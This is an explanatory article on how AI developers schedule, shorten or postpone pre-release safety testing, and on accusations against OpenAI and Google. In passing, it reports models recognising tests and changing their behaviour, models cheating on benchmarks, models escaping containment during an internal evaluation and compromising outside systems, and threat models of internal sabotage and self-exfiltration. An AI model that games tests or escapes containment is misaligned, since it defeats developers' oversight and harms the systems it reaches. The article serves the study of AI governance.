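# Deliberate delay of safety testing before AI models are released, and how it is judged

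## What is pre-deployment safety testing, and what would it mean to delay it deliberately?

Pre-deployment safety testing examines an AI model's dangerous abilities, behaviour and safeguards before the developer releases it to users. A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do much of this testing themselves and give outside organisations access for some of it. They report results in a public document called a system card. Because time is short before a launch, developers are repeatedly accused of having under-resourced, cut back or postponed a test to keep a launch date, or because they preferred not to know the result.

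### What the tests cover

Developers set out which dangers they test for, and how they will respond to the results, in written policies known as safety frameworks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that the most common dangers are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Developers typically set a threshold for each danger. OpenAI, for instance, rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it meaningfully helps someone with only basic technical training create a known threat.

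Testers can't measure such an ability just by asking the model for a recipe, because a model that refuses may still have the knowledge, and a user may later find a wording that gets round the refusal. They therefore test a version that rarely refuses, give it tools, and try to draw out the best performance that a determined attacker could. Even so, OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound on what the model can do.

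Testers also check whether the model itself deceives users, exceeds its permissions or works around restrictions when no one has asked it to. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, describes an audit of 2,300 sessions built on about 1,150 scenarios, most of them handwritten. One AI model probed the new model, and another scored the sessions on several dozen dimensions. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports the International AI Safety Report's finding that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, so a clean score on tests like these is weaker evidence of good conduct than it appears.

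Pre-deployment testing also covers a model's safeguards, which include its trained refusals, the filters that block dangerous answers, and monitoring. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) shows, using older models, why a test of ability can't replace a test of safeguards. The researchers first measured chemistry knowledge with harmless-looking questions, and two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, scored about the same, at 70 to 75% correct. They then rewrote the questions as requests that a would-be poisoner might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. A developer that had run only the knowledge test would have judged the two models equally risky.

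### Who tests, and who decides

Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that the companies developing AI models do much of the current testing themselves. External evaluators, some private and some governmental, also test models. In November 2026 OpenAI named four private evaluators that would get what it called "deep access" to its internal models and systems: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will judge whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

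The British government's AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025, by its own count. In the United States, CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluates models from major firms for cybersecurity and national security risks, according to a Royal Australian Air Force briefing. Neither resembles a drug regulator. When the British institute was new, techUK (2024) explained that it was not a regulator and that its evaluations would give early warning of harm but would not label systems "safe" or "unsafe".

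The developer decides whether to release a model. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to sufficiently reducing the risks of a model that reaches "High" before deploying it. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how the findings affect the company's risk assessment.

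Test results sometimes change whether or how a model is released. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could, unaided, discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and it gave the model to a small number of partners for defensive work instead of making it generally available. Anthropic says its framework did not require this, but by METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks published as of December 2025 contained conditions under which the company would halt a deployment. A bad result can therefore prevent a launch, which gives a developer a possible motive to avoid having the result before the planned release.

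### Slowing, narrowing and postponing

A developer *slows* a test when it gives the test too few resources to finish in time. Suppose a study of whether a model can help someone build a bioweapon needs six specialists for a month, and the company assigns two. If the model launches at the end of that month, the study will be only a third done, even though nobody cancelled it.

A company *narrows* a test when it cuts what the test covers. For example, it might plan to watch a new model carry out day-long programming jobs, where misbehaviour tends to show up late. Then, three weeks before launch, it might replace the long jobs with ten-minute ones and call the test complete.

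A developer *postpones* a test when it moves the test to after the model's release. For example, it might schedule a test attack on the model's filters for the last week of May, move it to July, and release the model on 1 June.

It makes sense to treat the three together because the person who has to approve the launch lacks the missing result whether it will arrive in July or never. This holds even for narrowing, which is arguably not delay, since the omitted tests may never be run.

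Safety testing is late, in this sense, if it finishes after the model is released, however long it takes. A six-month test is not late if the launch waits for it. Critics of AI developers therefore usually complain that testing is rushed, and rarely that it is slow. For example, if training overruns by two weeks and the release date holds, testing loses those two weeks. Testing periods are already short. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects testing periods from public documents, and most run from a few days to a few weeks.

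Developers keep to their release dates because their rivals do not wait. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 and later cited the competitive disadvantage of doing so as a reason for industry-wide standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, also pointed to competition, telling reporters in Dublin that it is very fierce and that companies do not seem to give enough time and resources to testing, according to Al Jadeed's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يهدد بكوارث أمنية كبرى.. وتحذير من العامين المقبلين!*. She was speaking about the companies as a group, so her remarks can't count as evidence against any one developer.

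### Late tests, late reports and late releases

News coverage uses "delay" for at least three different events, and an accusation that fits one of them often gets its evidence from another.

*Late testing* means that the test runs after the release. OpenAI launched its model GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, while its red teamers (people who attack a model to find its weak points) had access from early March until late June, according to the system card that miclchen quotes. Some of the testing therefore came after launch, but this doesn't show that a needed test was missing on 13 May. The red teamers had already had around ten weeks, and it is sensible to keep attacking a model after release.

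*Late publication* means that the test may have run on time but outsiders learn the result after the release, or never. The research firm SemiAnalysis went through 857 model releases by nine large Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine of those had results out by launch day, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). These figures measure how much an outsider can check. SemiAnalysis warned that failing to find a result in the documents it searched does not prove that nobody ran a test.

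*Late release*, in which a developer postpones a model's launch rather than its testing, is nearly the opposite of what critics complain about. OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Headlines about a "delayed" model usually refer to this kind of postponement.

### What the word "deliberate" has to add

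Every testing schedule is deliberate in a weak sense, because somebody chose the dates, the staffing and the list of tests while knowing that other tests were possible. No developer could run them all. If OpenAI is right that a measurement of ability only ever gives a lower bound, another month of work might always turn up something new, and every release would count as a deliberate delay of whatever test came next. To distinguish some releases from others, "deliberate" has to refer to what the developer wanted or knew about the particular test that was missing.

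A hypothetical company plans to finish a cyberattack test by 20 May and release its model on 1 June. The test doesn't finish until 20 June, but the company still releases the model on 1 June.

In the worst case, a manager expects the model to cross the threshold at which the company's own framework forbids release, and postpones the test until the result would come too late to affect the decision to release. This is *avoidant delay*, meaning delay intended to avoid a result.

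In another case, nobody fears the result, and most of the team expects it to be reassuring. But the machines arrived late and a rival is about to launch, so management knowingly releases the model without a test it considers necessary. This can be called *knowing delay*.

The people who approve the launch may instead believe that the test is finished, because nobody checked the tracker. This is *careless delay*. It may be disgraceful and do as much damage as deliberate delay, but no one chose to release the model without the result.

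The remaining possibility is *justified delay*, in which the company has a good reason to run the test later and does not leave the safety question open in the meantime. For example, the test environment might leak, and the company might ship the model without the tools an attacker would need until engineers have rebuilt the environment. Something like the first part of this example has happened. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, after incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access. That is a good reason to delay a test, but whether it would also justify releasing a model before the test is run depends on what other evidence the developer had about the same danger. A developer can easily pass off a good reason for delaying the test as a reason for releasing the model.

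Only avoidant and knowing delay are deliberate delay in the sense that matters here. Careless delay is a fault of another kind, and justified delay is ordinary scheduling, provided that no known safety need goes unmet. (Lawyers draw comparable lines between purpose, knowledge and negligence, with rules of their own for each.)

Including knowing delay in the definition is contestable, because a company that would have welcomed the result has not evaded anything. Its defenders will say that it merely took a business risk, but it knowingly took that risk with other people's safety. Much also depends on the word "needed", since a developer can always reply that the missing test was optional. The obvious standard is the developer's own framework. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared contained commitments on when or how often to evaluate. Where a framework leaves the timing open, it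 is much harder to show that the test was needed.

### Harm before release

So far the release has served as the deadline for testing, but METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that this is too late for some dangers. Thieves can steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained program) as soon as they exist. Employees can misuse a model that the public has never heard of. A model with unintended goals could also sabotage research or copy itself out of the company during internal deployment, when staff are using it for everyday work. A test that comes after months of internal deployment prevents none of this, even if it comes well before the launch. METR concluded that developers should test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and that tests before release are still necessary.

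In early 2025 this was mostly an argument about what could happen, but there is now a real case. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* gives the company's own account of a July 2026 incident in which its models got past the controls isolating them during internal cybersecurity evaluations. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. The incident supports METR's premise, but it also complicates METR's remedy, because the harm happened during a safety test, with safeguards turned down so that testers could see the full extent of the risk. Earlier testing therefore helps only if containment is ready before the tests begin.

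If METR is right, different safety tests are due at different times. A developer can wait until shortly before launch to test whether filters hold up against malicious customers, but it needs to test earlier whether the model will misuse the access that staff give it. A developer that finishes every test just before launch may therefore have run some of them months late.

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a new model as soon as evaluations made during training suggested that it was ready. It held Mythos back from internal tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and internal use began on 24 February 2026. Anthropic reports that the most worrying behaviour came to light only later, through monitored use inside the company. It attributes this partly to the short window, which steered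 the team towards blatant failures, and partly to the small group of testers, who could not reproduce the variety of real work. More time would help testers look for subtler failures, but it would do little to help a small group reproduce that variety. Some faults may show up only in use, where monitoring has to catch them.

OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a fixed wait instead. The developer would file a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor, and nobody could use that version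 for anything except safety testing until a set number of days had passed, ten at first and perhaps as many as 90 later. This would remove much of the incentive to rush the tests, since finishing them early would not bring internal use forward.

Delaying a model's public release for more testing protects the public from misuse by customers, but not from what the model can do inside the company in the meantime. AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment*, from mid-2026, points out that Anthropic had by then been using Mythos internally for four months without releasing it publicly. Its author worries that a growing gap between internal and public models leaves a few people in control of powerful systems and society unprepared, while the internal model helps to build its successor. He holds this view tentatively and grants that holding back a dangerous model probably reduces misuse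 in the short term. He recommends that developers not delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use.

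## How much time do safety tests need, and how much do testers get?

Showing that a developer cut a safety test short requires some idea of how long the test should have taken. The time varies widely. A computer can mark a thousand multiple-choice questions about viruses in minutes, whereas a study of whether a model helps real people plan an attack needs volunteers, supervisors and weeks of work. But most serious tests go through similar steps, and the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains a rough figure for how long those steps take together. The Code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted its safety chapter.

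### Where the time goes

An evaluator who wants to know whether a new model can break into a well-defended computer network first has to design a test or adapt an old one, and old tests become less useful over time. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, Amin Karbasi of the technology company Cisco complains of a "crisis in benchmarking". He says that if every model scores 95%, the developers may be training on the test.

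A harder test can be expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked his firm for a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. To do this responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, with the Russian and North Korean governments bidding up the price.

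Evaluators can do much of this before they have the model, but not *elicitation*, the work of drawing out the model's best performance. Signatories of the Code promise elicitation at least as good as a relevant attacker could manage. In practice, the evaluator tries different prompts and writes the software (the "scaffolding") that lets the model work through a long task. Sometimes the evaluator also fine-tunes the model, training it further on specialist material. Goldbach (2025) describes fine-tuning as costly because someone must first assemble the data, on virology for instance.

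A tool may crash halfway through a task, or the model may refuse an instruction that the evaluator thought was harmless, and either way the run is scored as a failure. Someone has to read the records of the runs to find out which failures reflect a real lack of ability. The others make a model look less capable than it is, so a rushed test of ability will tend to be too reassuring.

Repeating the runs takes longest when success is rare. Suppose the model gets into the network in one of every twenty attempts on average, which is often enough for a real attacker who can try a thousand times. If the attempts are independent, an evaluator who makes ten has a 60% chance of seeing no success (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and may well conclude that the model can't do it. It takes about sixty attempts to bring that chance below 5%. If the developer's system allows only ten attempts a day, one task takes six days,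 and a serious test has many tasks.

Finally, the evaluator has to interpret the results. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that models make this harder by recognising tests and cheating on them. Comparing the results with the developer's own helps, but evaluators may have little information about those results. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI assured it that nothing METR found contradicted the company's internal results.

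### Twenty business days

Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* promise to give their evaluation teams time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" the tests. The time needed depends on the danger, the method and how new the method is. According to an appendix, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most dangers and methods.

The sentence containing the number starts with "For example", so the number illustrates adequate time and does not set a minimum. A developer could reasonably argue that ten days was enough for a method its staff had already run on five earlier models, though even twenty might be too few for a completely new kind of test. But a signatory that gives its testers five days should be able to explain why that was enough, and this expectation is already useful for identifying delay.

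The figure is also limited as a yardstick because the appendix gives no reason for choosing twenty days over fifteen or forty. Time is only one of the resources it lists, along with enough computing power to run tests in parallel and repeat them, enough staff, and engineers who can find the bugs. A company could therefore wait the full twenty days and still slow a test by giving the team a tenth of the machines it needed.

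The promise covers the developer's own teams too, although people usually discuss the figure as something owed to outside evaluators. Covering the developer's teams matters because they do much of the testing, and outsiders rarely learn how many days they had.

### What a short window leaves out

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out what evaluators can do in different amounts of time. In one to three weeks, they can try basic prompts and known attacks and run public benchmarks. This often reveals obvious weaknesses and gives a rough idea of how close the model is to a danger threshold. They usually don't have time to design new methods, adapt existing ones to the model, build their own scaffolding or re-run failed tests. For these limits, the paper draws on METR's account of what constrained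 its work on OpenAI's o3.

With longer windows, evaluators can build tests for the particular model, fix them when they break and repeat them often enough to get statistically meaningful results. Charnock and colleagues expect this to uncover more hidden abilities. They also expect fewer false alarms, because an evaluator with time to check a worrying result will sometimes find that it was a mistake. This gives developers a selfish reason to want longer windows. However, the developer's staff have to supervise the outside evaluators for longer, and the release may be delayed.

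All this is expert judgement, based on published reports, earlier research and conversations with specialists. The paper does not measure how many dangers testers find in the fourth week that they would have missed in the first. Comparing releases doesn't answer this either. Goldbach relays that testers had six months with GPT-4 and found some of its dangers only after two months, while some testers of o3 had less than a week, but these were different models with different testers.

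The paper also assumes that an evaluator has the same number of staff however long the window is, so more days mean more expert hours. In practice, evaluators can sometimes make up for a short window by adding staff. Better access also helps. If a developer reveals the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, an evaluator can estimate how often something happens from fewer runs. Charnock and colleagues think better access can partly make up for a short window, but they warn that using deeper access properly also takes time. They recommend more than 20 business days for the deepest access they describe, which lets evaluators inspect and alter the model's internal workings.

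### What testers have had

The middle two rows of the table below come from Charnock and colleagues, and the other two come from the developers' own system cards.

| Model | Who tested it | Time with the model | Approximate business days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | OpenAI's red teamers | about ten weeks before launch | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | external evaluators | one week | 5 |
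| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Apollo Research and the British AI Security Institute | a week or less | 5 or fewer |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Anthropic's own staff | 24 hours before internal use | 1 |

The entry for Sonnet 4.5 is vague because the paper gives the window as "less than a week" in one place and one week in another. Either way, the evaluators had at most a quarter of the time in the Code's example. The Mythos row differs because more testing followed before customers got the model.

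Charnock and colleagues write that no frontier company appears to have given external evaluators more than 20 business days. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-4's six months, unless they mean only recent evaluations by organisations, not individual red teamers. They acknowledge that they had only public information and that actual access may have differed.

An evaluator that arrives with a well-developed set of tasks can learn a good deal even in five days. But Apollo was concerned that Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception might partly reflect the model recognising that it was being tested, and that kind of concern is difficult to resolve in a week. An evaluator would want to disguise the tests, run them again and compare the results.

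Testers' access to models seems to have got worse in 2026. Some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer caps how much they can use it, so an evaluator who has a model for five days may be able to test it for only part of that time. Axios doesn't name the testers or the developers, so its article can't show how common this is or support an accusation against any particular company.

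Chan traces the short windows, the limited access and the trouble paying for expensive tests to a common cause, which is that developers let evaluators in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. If he is right, evaluators have a reason to keep quiet about a window that was too short, and the public record probably understates the problem. (Evaluators also have an ordinary interest in asking for more time and better access, so their complaints need some discounting too.)

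Government testers may not be in a much stronger position. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that CAISI's evaluations may be rigorous but are not independent of the industry. *Kicking the Tires* (2026), by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, found it unclear what legal authority would let the president force developers to submit models for vetting. It suggested a voluntary testing period, which the government could set up under its existing powers.

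### Proposals for a minimum

Steven Adler, who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, published a post in April 2025 calling for a "minimum testing period" for frontier AI. Its subtitle gives the rationale: "When rushing wins, we all lose. Safety shouldn't put you behind." A developer that spends an extra month on tests gives its rivals a month's head start. If every developer had to spend that month testing, a careful company would lose much less ground to its rivals.

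That September, Adler returned to the idea on the podcast *Scaling Laws* with the law professor Kevin Frazier (Frazier and Adler, 2025). He said that developers increasingly want a system live within a few days of finishing it, and that a norm of waiting "at least a few weeks" might be better because some worthwhile tests take that long to run.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has since proposed that developers share models with a standards body before release. According to Marcus, in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, they would at first do so voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". Thirty calendar days contain about 21 business days, which is similar to the European figure, but "up to" makes this a maximum. Under a literal reading, a company could hand over its model on a Friday, launch it on Monday and still comply. Adler's proposal and the Code's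 example both use a number or a norm to set a minimum, which is what testers need.

An opinion piece in The American Bazaar argues that even thirty days is too short for a government agency to assess a frontier model comprehensively, since many important weaknesses emerge only after very heavy use. This is true, but the same objection applies to any length of testing before release, because none would catch weaknesses of that kind. A narrower test of whether the model can do a particular dangerous thing can be finished in weeks.

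The AI Evaluator Forum's 2025 standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. The conditions and recommendations that Charnock and colleagues cite from it concern access and information. Evaluators should have enough technical access to assess what they are testing. Where relevant, they should also get the model's standing instructions, details of how the developer trained it, the results of earlier internal tests and a list of known weaknesses. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, evaluators should be able to as well.

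These conditions also affect how much time is left for testing, because an evaluator who spends the first week asking for the right version of the model loses that week. Charnock and colleagues also point out that a common standard reduces the time the two sides spend negotiating terms. Evaluators need both good conditions and a minimum period, which would be worth little without those conditions, and even good conditions don't help much if the evaluator has only three days.

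### Would a fixed period work?

Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that it may change so much over 20 business days that the evaluator tests a version customers never use. A developer can avoid this by freezing the model at the start of the testing period, but then it has to delay releasing a finished product for a month. It could instead give evaluators a late version for the long tests and the final version for a quick repeat of the most important ones. The Code allows this, since signatories needn't duplicate earlier assessments that are still appropriate. The repeat still has to be rigorous, because a late round of training might add the ability that the long tests were meant to detect.

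If a compulsory wait starts when a company submits its final model, rivals may race to submit and then be unable to fix their frozen models during the wait. A rule would have to let developers repair faults found in that period without restarting the wait for every small change, and it is not obvious which changes should restart it.

Some tests don't need weeks. Adler spent about an hour and around 20 cents running a set of freely available tests for sycophancy (a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear). By his account, OpenAI had not run them, although they had been public since 2023. A minimum testing period would not have fixed this, because OpenAI already had enough time to run them. Requiring the test itself makes more sense for cheap automated tests, and the Code comes close to this. Signatories run lighter evaluations at set points throughout a model's life, for example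 when training reaches a certain size. They keep the slow, rigorous ones for a full assessment, which they must complete at least before the model goes on the market.

Small updates may not need a month either. Under the Code, a developer can skip outside evaluation if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through it. To qualify, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the old model's, apart from a negligible margin or a minor gain that doesn't materially raise the risk, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has materially increased. Charnock and colleagues are stricter, recommending at least 20 business days even for minor updates, which get their lightest level of access.

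The Code's exemption is sensible in principle, but it relies on benchmarks that may no longer distinguish between models. A new model may be far more dangerous than an old one even if both score 95% on an easy test. The Code does call for up-to-date benchmarks and a wide safety margin for measurement errors. If developers apply these requirements strictly, the exemption will save pointless work, but otherwise it could let a risky model go without thorough testing.

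The hardest problem for a minimum period is that a company can wait without testing. Under a twenty-day rule, it could assign nobody to test the model and still launch on the twenty-first day. annawang's proposal for a fixed wait before internal use has the same gap, because keeping staff from using the model for other work doesn't ensure that anyone tests it.

Adler warns in the same podcast that if companies must test only before public release, they may delay both the testing and the release while the risk builds up inside the company. Axios reports that some evaluators want outside testing to take place during training instead. METR, which also favours earlier testing, recommended in January 2025 that developers try to forecast what their next models will be able to do. A developer that expects a dangerous ability months ahead could then have the test ready before the model exists.

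A minimum testing period can still be useful, but it should count only the time when evaluators are able to test. The clock should start when they have working access to a stable version of the model, and stop whenever a usage cap or a broken connection keeps them from testing it.

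## Which developers have been accused of cutting tests short, and what did they answer?

The most detailed accusations concern OpenAI, partly because a lawsuit and a series of resignations have made its internal disputes public. Critics say it allowed too few days for tests, bypassed a safety review and supervised tests badly. They have also criticised Google for releasing a model without its safety report. Only some of these complaints are about deliberate delay.

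### GPT-4o and the one-week test

In 2023 OpenAI set up a "preparedness" team to test its models for catastrophic risks, meaning harms that could kill many people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The first major use of the new procedure was on GPT-4o, which launched in May 2024. That July the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. Three people familiar with the matter said that some of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry because the company's leaders had set a May launch date. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had also invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

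All three spoke anonymously, but an unnamed member of the preparedness team, speaking for OpenAI, agreed that the evaluations took one week. He said a week was enough to complete them, though he called the timing "squeezed" and said it was not the best way to do the testing.

He also described preparations that make the episode look less careless. In April he warned senior managers, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that time would be tight. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests in the weeks before launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", had held back some multimedia features to continue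 its safety work, and would allow more time in future.

The one-week figure can be right even though OpenAI's red teamers had ten weeks before the same launch. The preparedness team was waiting to start its own evaluations "the moment we have the model", as its representative put it, so its week probably began when a nearly finished model arrived.

The party is weak evidence, because OpenAI had a tested fallback version and could reasonably expect to launch something in May whatever the last tests found. The lack of time to think about the results is a more serious problem, since a test can finish before launch and still be of little use if nobody has time to question the result. The preparedness team warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal board that reads the risk scores and advises the company's leaders, that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

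It has not been proved that the team skipped any necessary work in the short week. Employees complained of pressure and said the new procedure was treated as an afterthought, but the article names no test that OpenAI dropped or left unfinished. It also quotes more general criticism from two former employees. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on long-term AI risks, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates, but he had left in February, before the disputed week, so he can't have been describing it from experience.

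If a week was enough, this was ordinary scheduling, though uncomfortably close to the deadline. It was knowing delay by slowing if a week was too short and the managers who heard the warning in April knew that. Avoidant delay fits the facts badly, because many employees expected the model to pass and the managers had agreed what to do if it failed. The EU Code gives an example of 20 business days, four times what the team had, but the Code did not yet exist, so its example doesn't settle whether a week was enough. GPT-4o was later the subject of lawsuits, and OpenAI withdrew an update to it for excessive flattery, but the disputed week was for testing catastrophic risks, so it is little evidence of how OpenAI tested for flattery.

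### Days instead of months for o3

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. Its sources were eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The newest of these models was o3. GPT-4, by comparison, had undergone six months of testing, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, one current tester called the approach "reckless" and thought OpenAI should be growing more cautious at this stage.

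Comparing six months of testing for GPT-4 with a few days for later models is not very fair, because OpenAI had automated many of its tests in the meantime and some of the work done on GPT-4 would not have needed repeating from scratch. The counterargument is that nobody finds certain dangers in a few days unless they already know where to look. Goldbach relays that GPT-4's testers found some of its dangers only after two months.

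METR's experience gives a better comparison, because it tested both o3 and OpenAI's previous flagship model, o1. TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* reports that METR publicly said it had "relatively little time" with o3 and that its testing was notably shorter than for o1. This account from a named organisation supports the claim that testing windows had shrunk, at least for one external evaluator, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI allowed so little time.

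The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had cut back what some of its tests covered. The company had committed itself to specialised tests for misuse, such as the development of biological weapons, which involve fine-tuning a model on custom data and bringing in outside experts. According to the newspaper, it had done this only with older and less capable models. Outsiders can check part of this claim. The Decoder points out that the safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model, mentions a biological task that GPT-4o could solve after fine-tuning but gives no such result for any newer model. OpenAI may have run tests that it didn't publish, but the gap in the published results is plain. (City AM has some researchers claiming, more broadly, that OpenAI no longer tests rigorously for risks such as biological weapons at all. The narrower claim about fine-tuning is easier to support.)

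A former technical employee had a different objection, calling it bad practice that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", intermediate versions of a model that the company then continued to develop.

Johannes Heidecke, who then led OpenAI's safety systems, answered that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI pointed to its automated tests and said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It also said that there was no standard requirement for steps such as fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

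Automation addresses only part of the criticism, because people still have to do much of the fine-tuning. The lack of an industry standard is irrelevant if OpenAI had promised the tests itself. Its answer about checkpoints is plausible, but only OpenAI could check its claim that they were "nearly identical".

The complaint about time is an allegation of slowing. It has the same weakness as the GPT-4o case, because the reports name no needed test that was unfinished at release. The complaint about fine-tuning is an allegation of narrowing. OpenAI would find it harder to blame that on an oversight, because it presumably knew which models it had fine-tuned. If the fine-tuning tests were needed, the narrowing would be knowing delay.

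The published accounts contain no evidence that anyone at OpenAI feared what fine-tuning would show. A company that feared crossing one of its own thresholds would have a reason to skip fine-tuning, because it tends to reveal more of what a model can do. But fine-tuning is also slow and expensive, which is enough to explain why a company in a hurry would skip it.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its missing model card

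In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it promoted as its most capable model yet, without a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported on 9 April that there was still no card. Anyone could confirm this online, unlike the length of a testing window.

In July 2023, Google agreed at the White House to publish reports on its major new models, including the safety evaluations it had conducted. The promise covered any public release more powerful than the state of the art at the time, and Nolan and Kahn think Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly qualified. Google made similar promises under a code of conduct the G7 countries drew up later that year, and again at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

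A Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the model had undergone "pre-release testing, including internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", and that a fuller report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not answer a question about whether the British or American government's institute had tested the model, although Google had given the British institute earlier generations of Gemini.

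Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, argued that companies that can't keep even their own basic promises on safety and transparency "are clearly releasing models too quickly". That may be true of the industry, but a missing document doesn't show it. A company can finish its tests in good time and then take weeks to write them up or argue about how much to disclose. Still, outsiders couldn't check Google's statement until the company published the card.

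The case shows that Google published its report late, but not whether any testing was late. Google knew on launch day that it had not published a card, so it was at least knowingly late in disclosure. Earlier that year, OpenAI also released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the system card. Neither case shows that a needed safety test was missing at release.

### Sworn testimony about bypassed reviews

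Some of the evidence about OpenAI was given under oath, in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now has a rival company, xAI. Musk claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. On 6 May 2026 the court in Oakland, California, heard a recorded deposition by Murati, who had since left OpenAI to run her own AI company. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, she said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models before release. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no".

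Murati had checked the claim with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, according to a court report that TechYes (2026) reproduces. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, seems to have described the same exchange earlier, in memos he wrote to fellow board members before they briefly removed Altman in November 2023. Gizmodo's *Anonymous Sources Detail Sam Altman’s Alleged Untrustworthiness in New Report* summarises a New Yorker investigation that drew on the memos. In Sutskever's account, the general counsel told Murati that he was "confused where sam got that impression".

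Tasha McCauley, a former board member, identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. She accused Altman of misleading others about whether it needed an internal safety review before launch, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. Murati, Sutskever and McCauley made much the same accusation, but they can't be counted as three independent witnesses. Murati was describing her own conversation with Altman, and the other two may have learned of it from her.

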